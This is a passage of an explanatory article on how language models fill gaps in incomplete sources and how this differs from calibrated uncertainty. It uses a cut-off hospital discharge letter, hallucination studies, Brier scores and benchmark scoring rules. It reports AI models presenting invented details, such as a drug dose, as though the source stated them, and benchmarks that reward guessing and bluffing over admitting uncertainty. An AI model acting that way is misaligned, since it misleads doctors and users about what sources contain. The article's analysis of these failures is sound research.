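# How language models fill gaps in incomplete sources, and how this differs from calibrated uncertainty

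## What a gap in a source is, and four ways to respond to it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. People use these models to summarise reports, answer questions about contracts and pull figures out of scanned forms, and the material they supply is often incomplete. A source gap is information that the task needs but that the supplied text, image, file or tool result (the output of another program that the model calls) does not contain. Language models often respond with plausibility-filling, which means filling the gap with something that fits and presenting it as if the source contained it. This differs from calibrated uncertainty, where the confidence attached to a claim matches how often claims of that kind are true.

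Suppose a hospital sends a patient home with a discharge letter for her family doctor. According to the letter, she has high blood pressure and the ward has started her on amlodipine, a common drug for it. The doctor's office has a scan of the letter, but the scanner missed the bottom of the page, so the text ends at "Dose:". The office gives the scan to a language model and asks what dose the patient takes.

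The model could answer that she takes 5 mg a day. This is plausibility-filling, because a reader couldn't tell from the answer that the figure wasn't copied off the page. It could answer that the dose line is missing and that 5 mg is the most likely figure, since doctors often prescribe it. This is a marked inference, which fills a gap with content that is labeled as inferred and given some degree of confidence. The model could also answer only that the scan ends before the dose, or it could ask for the complete page.

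Reporting the missing line and asking for it are both forms of abstention, which means declining to give a definite answer. Asking is more useful when somebody is there to reply, but a program that processes ten thousand letters overnight has nobody to ask. If the model reported the dose missing when it was in a table on page two, that would be over-abstention.

Something close to the invented case has happened with real records. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, on notes from 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. The models were instructed to turn each note into a discharge summary and add nothing that was not in the note. De-identification, the removal of details that could reveal who a patient is, had left gaps in the notes. Reviewers found invented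 content in 42% of GPT-4's summaries. The most common kind, 15 of the 48 cases they sorted, was text that GPT-4 had written to fill one of those gaps. In one summary, it gave a diagnosis of vertigo, probably from a stroke, for a patient who had actually had a migraine. A senior physician scored the potential harm of that error at 6 out of 7, although the average for invented content was 0.42.

A hospital working from intact notes would not have these particular gaps, and both models date from 2023. The 42% also counts whole summaries, and counting by sentence gives a much lower figure. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites Asgari and colleagues, who checked 12,999 sentences in model-written clinical notes and found invented content in 1.47% of them. It adds that 44% of those inventions could have affected diagnosis or treatment. Still, the San Francisco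 study shows that GPT-4 filled gaps even when explicitly told to add nothing.

### Source gaps, memory gaps and contradictions

A fact can follow from a source that doesn't state it. If the letter had read "two 2.5 mg tablets each morning", a daily dose of 5 mg would follow by addition, and there would be no gap. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) offer a test in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A statement is attributable to a source if an ordinary reader would agree with it when it is prefaced by "According to" and the source's name. Their example is an encyclopedia paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth, February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968. A reader would agree that, according to the paragraph, Harrison was 25 when the album came out, although it doesn't state his age. The cut-off letter does have a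 gap, because no dose passes the test.

A gap can also be in the model's memory rather than in a document it was given. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in autumn. The model had not reliably learned the date, and nothing in the question could supply it.

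The two kinds of gap often occur together, as they do in the letter, since the model's training data presumably contained nothing about this patient. But a source can also omit a fact that the model learned in training. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) describes a news article about the race for mayor of London that does not mention the year. One model's summary correctly placed the election in 2016. The two kinds of gap also have different remedies. More training data can teach a model the year of the London election, but what a ward doctor wrote on the strip of paper that the scanner missed can only come from the page itself or somebody who has seen it.

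A model can contradict a source even when the source has no gap, as when the letter gives 10 mg and the model answers 5 mg. Maynez and colleagues call this type of error intrinsic, because the summary misrepresents material from the document, and they call an addition from outside the document extrinsic. Williams and colleagues similarly separated inaccuracies from hallucinations, and counted an error as a hallucination only if the correct value was not in the note. They found at least one hallucination in 42% of GPT-4's summaries and at least one inaccuracy in 10%. Hallucinations of this kind are also more tedious to catch, because a reviewer has to read the entire note to be sure that the detail is nowhere in it, while a single line is enough to confirm a contradiction.

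### "Hallucination" and "confabulation"

Researchers use "hallucination" for memory gaps, source gaps and contradictions, and its meaning has changed over time. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to machine translation research, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Summarisation researchers then used it for content the document did not support, and once models began to answer questions without a document, it came to cover false statements in general. Surveys now tend to use two classes. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), for instance, separates factuality hallucinations, which conflict with world knowledge or cannot be verified against it, from faithfulness hallucinations, which go beyond the material in the prompt.

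The discharge letter shows how these definitions differ. Suppose the model answers 5 mg without any label, and 5 mg is the true dose. Maynez and colleagues would call this a factual hallucination, because the letter does not support it. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors, so a correct answer cannot be one. Liu and colleagues classify each claim as true, false or unknown relative to a chosen body of facts, and count an output as a hallucination only if it contains a false claim. The claim that the patient takes 5 mg is true relative to the hospital's prescribing record and unknown relative to the letter alone, so under their definition the answer is not a hallucination in either case.

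A definition that covers only false claims about the patient can therefore miss plausibility-filling. But the answer also implies that the letter contains the dose, which is false whatever dose the patient actually takes.

This confusion affects what researchers measure. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers from five leading conferences with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Only 23% treated detecting hallucinations as a separate task from estimating uncertainty. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought the two should be kept separate, but only 4 reported having done so. A published hallucination rate may therefore count "I'm not sure, perhaps 5 mg" the same as a flat "5 mg", though these are very different answers for the doctor's office.

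Some writers prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination". It is the clinical term for a false memory that a patient produces without meaning to deceive. Sui, Duede and colleagues give three reasons for the preference in *Confabulation* (2024): the word does not suggest that a program perceives things, it carries less stigma for people with mental illness, and healthy people confabulate too. They concede that both words are human analogies borrowed from psychiatry. The US standards agency NIST has adopted "confabulation" in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), where it means confidently presented false content, including output that diverges from the input.

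Plausibility-filling most closely resembles the clinical phenomenon of provoked confabulation, in which a person who does not know the answer to a question gives one anyway. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes a dataset built on this procedure. One invented answer, about a type of American retirement account, used only proper financial terms but included a flat 15% withdrawal tax that does not exist. A made-up "5 mg" is plausible in the same way because it is a real tablet strength, in the right unit, and appears where a dose belongs.

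"Confabulation" has no settled meaning either. Kim and colleagues, who give it a narrower meaning, ask a model the same question in many equivalent wordings and under several settings. If the model never gives the correct answer and never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation. If some wording does bring out the correct answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. This is a sensible test for memory, because a correct answer under a new wording suggests that the model had the fact all along. It would work badly on the letter, where only three or so doses are plausible. A handful of rewordings would probably produce the true dose by luck, and we would mistake a guess for knowledge.

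It also matters whether the gap is visible. *Critical Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to propose missing events in historical archives. It separates known unknowns, where the location of the gap is marked, from unknown unknowns, where someone must first find the gap. The word "Dose:" with nothing after it is a known unknown, while a lost second page that nothing on the first page refers to would be an unknown unknown.

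### Calibration and the Brier score

The standard example of calibration is a weather forecaster. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Dawid described checking calibration by taking all the days on which the forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain and counting how many had rain. If the long-run share is 30%, and the forecaster's other percentages also match how often it rained, the forecaster is well calibrated. The same check works for a language model. About 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence should be true. Calibration is a property of many claims taken together, so nobody can tell from one letter whether a model is calibrated.

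It is also a modest standard. As Dawid pointed out, a forecaster could meet it by quoting the long-term frequency of rain every single day, whatever the sky looked like. Separating that forecaster from a skilled one takes a score that also rewards telling wet days from dry ones. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed such a score at the US Weather Bureau. The forecaster gives each possible outcome *j* a probability *f*ⱼ. Afterwards *E*ⱼ is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others, and the score for the forecast is

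Σⱼ (*f*ⱼ − *E*ⱼ)²

averaged over all forecasts. Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and complete confidence in something that did not happen scores 2. In Brier's sample of ten forecasts it rained three times. Putting down 30% on every occasion would have been perfectly calibrated and would have scored 0.42; the real forecasts scored 0.19.

In an example with invented figures, 60% of patients like the one in the discharge letter take 5 mg, 30% take 10 mg and 10% take 2.5 mg. One model gives 5 mg as certain, while another gives all three doses with their probabilities.

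| True dose | Chance (invented) | Score for certainty in 5 mg | Score for the honest 60/30/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mg | 60% | 0 | 0.26 |
| 10 mg | 30% | 2 | 0.86 |
| 2.5 mg | 10% | 2 | 1.26 |
| Expected score | | 0.80 | 0.54 |

The certain answer does better in six letters out of ten, but it loses on average because each miss carries the full 2-point penalty. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself". If *p*ⱼ are the true frequencies, the expected score of any forecast is (1 − Σ *p*ⱼ²) + Σ (*f*ⱼ − *p*ⱼ)². The first part is 0.54 here, and no way of reporting can lower it, because it reflects how uncertain the dose is. The second part is the penalty for reporting something other than the true frequencies, which is 0.26 for the certain answer and zero for the honest one.

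The formula assumes that the honest model has the right frequencies. A model that sincerely put 95% on 5 mg would report its estimate faithfully but still be badly calibrated. A bare statement that the dose is missing contains no probabilities, so the Brier score cannot rank it against the other answers until someone assigns a score to abstaining. Much work on language models uses a simpler version of the score, which runs from 0 to 1 and covers only whether one given answer is right. On that scale, certainty in 5 mg has an expected score of 0.40, and 60% confidence in it has an expected score of 0.24.

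### Why a calibrated reader owes two reports

These calculations concern the patient's dose, but the doctor's office asked about the letter. A calibrated reader should tell the office how likely each dose is and that the letter does not state the dose. The reader should be about 60% confident that the dose is 5 mg and close to certain that the dose line is missing.

The first report can mislead without the second, even when its numbers are accurate, because a percentage alone doesn't show how the model arrived at its answer. "5 mg, about 60% sure" might mean that the page has a smudged figure that looks like a 5, in which case the office should enlarge the scan. It might also mean that the model inferred the dose from general prescribing habits, in which case enlarging the scan won't help and somebody should ring the ward.

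This is also why a correct guess can still misreport its source. Suppose again that the true dose is 5 mg and the model gives it without labeling it as a guess. The answer is true of the patient, but it fails the test of Rashkin and colleagues, since nobody reading the letter would agree that, according to the letter, she takes 5 mg. They designed the test to check only whether a source supports a statement, regardless of whether the statement is true. A model whose guesses were right 99% of the time would still misreport the letter every time it left off the label.

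The guess does harm because it looks like evidence. A family doctor already knows which doses of amlodipine are common, so a guess from the same general knowledge adds nothing about this particular patient. Without a label, however, it reads as confirmation from the ward, and the doctor has no reason to phone and confirm the dose. Some cases are milder. Few readers of a news summary would object to a correct "2016", and Maynez and colleagues accept additions from background knowledge if they are true and improve the summary. In their own study, though, more than 90% of the additions from outside the article were wrong.

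### Where the answer comes from: training and retrieval

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, they adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the text of a very large collection well. Kalai and colleagues describe the resulting base model as an approximation of the distribution of that text, and argue mathematically that it will produce some errors even if every document in the collection is correct. A model would learn during pretraining that "5 mg" often follows "amlodipine".

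Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions, and developers often also use it to reduce hallucinations. Much of it relies on reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training shifts the parameters towards answers with higher scores. The scores derive from people's judgements in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and from another model's judgements in the variant with AI feedback. Direct preference optimisation skips the separate scoring step and trains on pairs of better and worse answers. If the people or programs that judge the answers prefer a neat "5 mg" to a report that the line is missing, post-training will make the neat answer more common.

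Retrieval happens later, when someone uses the finished model, and does not change the model's parameters. A search program finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input along with the question. Retrieval can make up for a gap in memory by giving the model a page it never learned. It can also create a source gap. If the search returns last year's discharge letter, written before the patient started amlodipine, the dose is missing from the model's input even though the right letter, which includes it, is in the hospital's files.

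## Why training on text produces plausible details where facts are missing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their argument, that a base model will make errors even after training on accurate text. They compare writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will also write false ones, and their proof puts a lower limit on how many.

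### From recognising errors to writing them

The argument starts with all the plausible texts that a model might write, leaving out gibberish. The set *V* holds the valid texts, including "I don't know", and the set *E* holds those that contain an error. |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of texts in each. The training text is assumed to contain no errors. Real training text has plenty, so real error rates should be higher than the argument's lower limit.

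Next comes a test of recognition. Half of the test items are valid texts, in the proportions in which they occur in the training distribution, the idealised source that the training documents come from. The other half are texts picked at random from *E*. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. If the probability is above 1/|*E*|, the text counts as valid, and otherwise it counts as an error. The theorem then states that

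*g* ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

Here *g* is the share of the model's output that contains errors, and *m* is the share of test items that it misclassifies. The ratio |*V*|/|*E*| is small when wrong answers far outnumber valid ones. A question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio is 2/364, or about 0.005.

The last term, *δ*, measures calibration. For the texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|*E*|, *δ* is the difference between their share of the model's output and their share of the training distribution. Requiring a small *δ* is much weaker than Dawid's test for weather forecasters, since it uses only one threshold. A model that had learned nothing and gave every plausible text the same probability would have a *δ* of zero.

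The factor of 2 applies to both ways of failing the test. Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts a false text because the model gives it a probability above the threshold. The false texts share half of the test equally, so this one makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of it. The model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|*E*|, over twice as much. Now suppose the classifier wrongly rejects valid texts that make up 30% of the training distribution, and therefore 15% of the test. If *δ* is zero, 30% of the model's own output must also fall below the threshold. Nearly all of that 30% must be errors, because it can include at most |*V*| valid texts, each with a probability of no more than 1/|*E*|.

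Pretraining keeps *δ* small because it adjusts the model to make the training text as probable as possible. If texts above the threshold made up 80% of the model's output but only 70% of the training distribution, making them all slightly less likely would improve its predictions. A model flexible enough to make this simple correction will usually have made it by the end of training.

The table applies the inequality to three imaginary models and one person's birthday. It assumes that the training distribution always gives her correct date.

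| Model | *m* | *δ* | Minimum error rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has not learned the date and picks one at random | 0.5 | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Has learned the date and always gives it | 0 | 0 | none | 0% |
| Always answers "I don't know" | 0.5 | 1 | none | 0% |

The model that always answers "I don't know" recognises the date no better than the one that guesses. It avoids errors only by always writing something that the training distribution never contains for this person, which makes its *δ* as large as possible.

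### Facts that appear only once in training

To turn this into a prediction, we need to estimate how many birthdays a model had no chance to learn. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much is missing from a collection without listing it, and the statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list. If she picks a recorded bird at random, there is a 20% chance that none of the other 99 belongs to its species. Comparing the next bird she sees with all 100 is nearly the same test, so the chance that it belongs to a new species is also about 20%.

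The singleton rate is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, not counting answers such as "I don't know". If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are singletons, a new statement from the same source has about a 20% chance of giving a birthday that isn't in the training data.

A model cannot separate the true date from the false ones in those cases. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, treats the missing dates as if they were drawn at random after training, since nothing in training depended on them. The classifier is then no better than a coin toss on these people, so it misclassifies about half of the missing 20%. The theorem's factor of 2 doubles this, so the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

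The full result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

*g* ≥ *s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

where *s* is the singleton rate, *N* is the number of training examples and |*E*| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The term with *N* allows for bad luck in which facts the training data happened to include. It is far from negligible. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates and a *δ* of zero, a million training examples would guarantee an error rate of only about 8%, and it takes 100 million to reach 18%. The limit of "about 20%" therefore applies to very large collections.

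This claim holds even if a model remembers the facts that appear only once in training. The supplement describes a perfectly calibrated model that memorises every date in its training data, including the singletons. When it answers about anyone else, it picks a date at random. Its error rate is close to the singleton rate, and all its errors are about people whose birthdays were not in the training data.

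This imaginary model also outputs "I don't know", but only as often as that answer follows the question in the training distribution. Adding such answers to the training text would not solve the problem, because a calibrated base model reproduces how often writers admitted ignorance, which has little to do with what the model failed to learn.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found in controlled simulations that hallucination rose roughly in line with the singleton rate. They also deliberately made models less calibrated by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, which in some cases halved the hallucination rate. Both results fit the inequality, although simulations are much tidier than web text.

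The singleton rate does not account for every invention. It correctly suggests that models should do well on capital cities, which appear often in training text. But academic papers also tend to be mentioned many times, on web pages, in CVs and in other papers, and models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is a poor model, meaning one that stores titles less reliably than a database would. Their limit is a minimum error rate, so other sources of error can add to it.

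### Calibrated across many answers, flat in each one

Good calibration can lead to errors in a language model, even though it makes a forecaster trustworthy, because the model uses its probabilities to choose words instead of reporting them to the reader.

In the discharge letter example, with its invented figures, a base model that had learned how common each dose is would, over many completions, write 5 mg in 60% of them, 10 mg in 30% and 2.5 mg in 10%. This distribution is perfectly calibrated, but each completion gives a single dose, stated as flatly as the hospital would have stated it. A reader who sees only one completion cannot tell that the next might have given a different dose.

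Such a model is also wrong more often than it needs to be. The chance that a randomly chosen answer matches the patient's true dose is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 46%, so the model is wrong 54% of the time. A model that always wrote 5 mg would be wrong 40% of the time, but its answers would no longer reflect the real spread of doses.

A base model completing a ward doctor's letter could write "probably 5 mg", but it rarely would, because it predicts what the doctor would have written, and the doctor knew the dose. Most documents come from people who had the relevant facts in front of them, so a good imitation of their text sounds confident even where the model can only roughly predict what they would have written.

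In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple (2025) directly measured calibration across answers. They put each question to a model 50 times and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. If a model is calibrated in this sense, then on questions where 70% of its answers agree, the most common answer is right about 70% of the time. They ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using trivia, short factual questions and mathematics problems.

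Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with under a billion parameters. The larger or more accurate models were no better calibrated than the rest, so calibration appears to be separate from how much a model knows.

Their explanation resembles the argument for a small *δ*. If a model gave the same answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer was right only 60% of the time, making the answer less likely would improve the model's predictions, so pretraining should make that change. This argument only works if the model can predict the spread of its own answers before it starts writing. Models seem able to do this when asked for the capital of France, but not when asked for the result of a long calculation. When base models wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems before answering, they were poorly calibrated. On school-level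 problems, their most common answer was almost always right but only slightly more frequent than the alternatives, so the models were underconfident.

A user would have to compare all 50 answers to get this information, but people usually ask a model only once.

### How far the theorem applies to a cut-off letter

The theorem concerns gaps in a model's memory, but part of its reasoning also applies to gaps in a source, such as the missing dose line. The patient's dose, like an unseen birthday, had no influence on training. If the letter gives no other clue, a model that names a dose can only guess from general prescribing habits, and with the invented figures it would be wrong at least 40% of the time.

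The singleton rate does not apply to a new patient's letter, because it estimates how often a question will concern something absent from the training data, and we already know the letter's details are absent. The inequality is also weaker when there are only a few plausible answers. With three possible doses, there are two wrong answers and two valid ones, the true dose and a report that the dose is missing. The ratio |*V*|/|*E*| is then 1, so the inequality gives a minimum error rate above zero only for a model that is worse than chance at recognising errors.

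Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for questions with few options, and their example resembles a source gap. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the two before it. When such a model completes "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He", it uses only "out of" both times. It therefore has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", and if the two sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. But this result assumes that exactly one answer is valid and that the model can't abstain, whereas the doctor's office would welcome being told that the dose is missing.

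If the hospital removes names from its letters, two patients could have identical cut-off letters but take different doses, so "5 mg" would be right for one and wrong for the other. Kalai and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that their definition of an error does not cover cases that depend on context outside the prompt and the response.

The most important difference is that a model can detect a gap in a source by reading it. The text of a letter shows whether it states a dose, whereas no pattern separates true birthdays from false ones, so better reading would not help with birthdays. If we count every answer that the letter does not support as an error, including a lucky "5 mg", a model could learn to recognise those errors from examples, as it learns to recognise misspellings. Its misclassification rate could in principle fall to nearly zero, and the theorem would then set no minimum on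 how often it fills the gap. The statistics therefore explain why a base model's guess about the dose will often be wrong, but they do not show that it has to guess.

### Training documents with missing parts

Another explanation is that training text is full of gaps. Web pages refer to charts, photographs and attachments, but the software that prepares training data often keeps only the words. A model might be trained on thousands of sentences like "As the chart below shows, sales rose by 12%" without any of the charts. The best prediction is then text that continues as if the chart were there, because the original author was writing with the chart in place.

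Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, suggested in her post *'simulator' framing and confusions about LLMs* that models describe the contents of text they have not received partly because they trained on documents whose images or other parts had been stripped out. She distinguished this behavior from getting facts wrong and expected it to be much easier to fix. She offered no experiment to support her conjecture, but it fits plausibility-filling better than the singleton rate does because it concerns a claim about the source itself.

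The closest experimental evidence involves documents split during the preparation of training data. For efficiency, developers commonly join documents end to end and cut the result into pieces of equal length, which splits many of the documents. *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a news report about an earthquake at 7 a.m. on a Monday, followed by a summary that mentions "Monday morning". If the cut falls between them, the model learns to write "Monday morning" from text that contains no day or time, so training in effect rewards it for supplying a detail that its source lacks.

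Ding and colleagues developed a way to arrange training documents so that only those too long to fit in one training sequence are cut. They trained models of the same design on the same kind of data with and without this method, then checked the code the models generated for names that were used but never defined, a clear case of an unsupported detail. With the new method, the share of programs with this fault fell from 9.52% to 3.97% on one set of programming problems and from 5.10% to 2.41% on another. The models trained this way were also better at following a passage that contradicted what they had learned in training.

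The results for summaries were less consistent. When the training pieces were short, an automatic measure of faithfulness to news articles rose from 32.77% to 39.55%. With longer pieces it hardly changed, and on a second set of articles there was no significant difference at either length.

This is good evidence that missing context in training leads to unsupported details later. It is weaker evidence for Barnes's conjecture, because keeping documents whole does not restore images that were never in the text. The experiments also did not test whether a model would report that something was missing. A model could stop using undefined names just because it had become better at using the definitions it was given.

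### What post-training does to calibration

These arguments all apply to base models, but people mostly use models that have been through post-training. Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. It would be easy to build a program that never hallucinated by having it look up a fixed set of questions in a database, do sums with a calculator and answer "I don't know" to everything else. In OpenAI's summary of the paper, Kalai and colleagues make the same point about language models, which "can abstain when uncertain".

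By their measure, though, such a program would be badly calibrated, like the model in the table that always answers "I don't know". In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues accept this and write that aligned models, those trained to behave as their developers intend, should be poorly calibrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a position paper, treats the loss of calibration in post-training as damage. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a model can lose calibration in different ways. If it used to write a dose and now reports that the line is missing, its output departs from the training distribution, but it is more useful to the office. If it used to write 5 mg in 60% of its answers and now does so in 95%, although only 60% of such patients take that dose, it has become overconfident, and asking it again no longer reveals the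 uncertainty.

Most measurements suggest that language models are overconfident. The best-known example comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, whose charts Kalai and colleagues reprint. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that the pretrained model gave to the options A to D matched how often they were correct. After reinforcement learning, the match was noticeably worse.

Later studies have found the same in other models. Nakkiran and colleagues found that many of the post-trained models they tested were miscalibrated, typically overconfident. They also compared three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The base model and a version trained only to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated, but a third version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation was much worse. They attribute this to the training objective. Imitating examples uses the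 same kind of objective as pretraining, which penalises misplaced confidence, while preference training has no such penalty built in.

*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) complicates that account. It compared open models with and without instruction tuning on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and found that tuning on example answers alone also led to overconfidence. However, it measured the probabilities of lettered options, while the first study measured agreement among 50 written answers. The first study also tested only three versions of a single model, which is weak evidence for a general rule. The second study reduced overconfidence, with little change in accuracy, by using label smoothing, in which training treats the recorded next word as very likely rather than certain.

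The conversational format may add to the effect. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites a finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when a user proposes it. If the same is true when a model fills a gap in a source, asking it whether it is sure of the 5 mg it has just written would be a poor check.

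Reinforcement learning does not have to make models overconfident. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) has a model answer each question several times and adds a second reward to the usual one for being correct. Correct answers earn more if they agree with the model's other answers, and incorrect ones earn more if they disagree. This encourages the model to vary its answers more when it is wrong. However, the method deliberately does not ask the model to state its confidence, so a doctor's office would still have to ask several times to learn that a dose was in doubt.

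## How scoring and reasoning training reward a guess over an admission

Developers judge their progress in post-training largely by test scores, and Kalai and colleagues argue that most of these tests favour a model that guesses. The scores can shape a model even if developers never train it on the test questions, because they use the scores to choose training data, designs and methods.

### Why abstaining never wins when only right answers score

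Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. Suppose the question is what dose the patient in the discharge letter takes, and the answer key has the true dose from the hospital's records. With the invented figures used earlier, "5 mg" has an expected score of 0.6, while saying that the dose line is missing always scores 0. Even "2.5 mg", which is right for one patient in ten, has a higher expected score (0.1) than the honest answer.

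Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. If there is a finite list of plausible answers and one of them must be right, at least one has a probability above zero, so giving it has a higher expected score than abstaining. The proof makes no assumptions about how the model works, so it also applies to models that can search for documents. If the search finds nothing useful, a guess still has a higher expected score than saying so.

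If two models have the same knowledge, but one admits when it is unsure and the other always guesses, the one that guesses will score higher as soon as one of its guesses is right. A developer who chooses by score will therefore prefer it.

The proof assumes that the grader never accepts an abstention as the right answer. This makes sense for birthdays, since everyone has one, but a test of incomplete sources can work differently. If the question asked what dose the *letter* gives, the correct answer could be "none", and reporting the gap would earn the point. Kalai and colleagues mention one such test, the Bias Benchmark for QA. In one of its questions, a Christian and a Muslim run from the scene of a bombing, and the model must say who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. Right-or-wrong scoring therefore discourages reports of a gap only when the answer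 key always gives a definite answer.

### A survey of ten benchmarks

The best-known benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, nearly always reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". These nine include multiple-choice exams such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two collections of mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. They also include SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, where a faulty fix and an admission of uncertainty count equally as failures.

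The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades responses to real users' requests from 1 to 10. A score of 3 or 4 means the response does not help the user solve the problem, and a 5 or 6 means it is fair but has some faults, such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an answer with invented details. Kalai and colleagues inferred this from the grading instructions and did not test it by submitting answers.

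Several of the other benchmarks also use language models as graders, usually to decide whether two mathematical answers are equivalent. These graders sometimes accept long answers that are wrong, which further rewards bluffing.

Humanity's Last Exam reports a calibration error alongside accuracy, based on the confidence that models state. Kalai and colleagues do not think this solves the problem. A model could answer every question wrongly, state 0% confidence each time and have a calibration error of zero. Its users would still receive only false answers, and some would ignore the stated confidence.

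Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and their popularity changes. One of the four leaderboards stopped updating in 2025. The survey covers only how the tests award points. Years of choosing models by these scores have plausibly made models more inclined to guess, but the survey cannot measure how much of any model's guessing comes from this.

### Confidence targets

School exams have the same problem, and some have addressed it by deducting points for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same for language models and stating the rule in each question. The question would give a confidence target *t*, and the model should answer only if its probability of being right is above *t*. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

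The penalty makes the target the break-even point. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. The table applies this to the guess of 5 mg, with its 60% chance of being right.

| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of a 60% guess | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
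| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = +0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0 | Abstain |

The first version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* prints a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but the formula gives 3, which the *Nature* version uses. With a penalty of 2, the break-even point would be 67%, so a model that was 70% sure would gain by answering despite being instructed not to.

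The same incentive can be expressed as a reward in which a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and abstaining scores the target, *t*. At a target of 0.75, the guess of 5 mg has an expected score of 0.6, while "I don't know" scores 0.75. These scores differ from those in the table, but the better choice at each target is the same.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, but graders have usually applied them without stating them in the question. No single model can then be best at every penalty, because higher penalties favor more cautious models. If the question states the confidence target, one model can do well at every setting by answering more often at a target of 0.5 than at 0.9.

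Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. Unlike Dawid's forecaster, the model never has to state a percentage. An auditor can ask the same questions with different confidence targets and count the right and wrong answers. If a model answers only when it is more than 75% sure, over three quarters of its answers should be right. If only half are right, the model is overconfident.

They also want these targets added to tests that developers already care about, such as SWE-bench. A new hallucination test would have less influence if the well-known tests still rewarded guessing.

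### The open-rubric experiments

In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues call a question "open rubric" if it includes the scoring rules for errors and abstentions. In February 2026 they tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on such questions. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president.

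The experiment tested whether scores would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations. With this method, the model answers each question twice, then judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first one. Otherwise it responds "I don't know".

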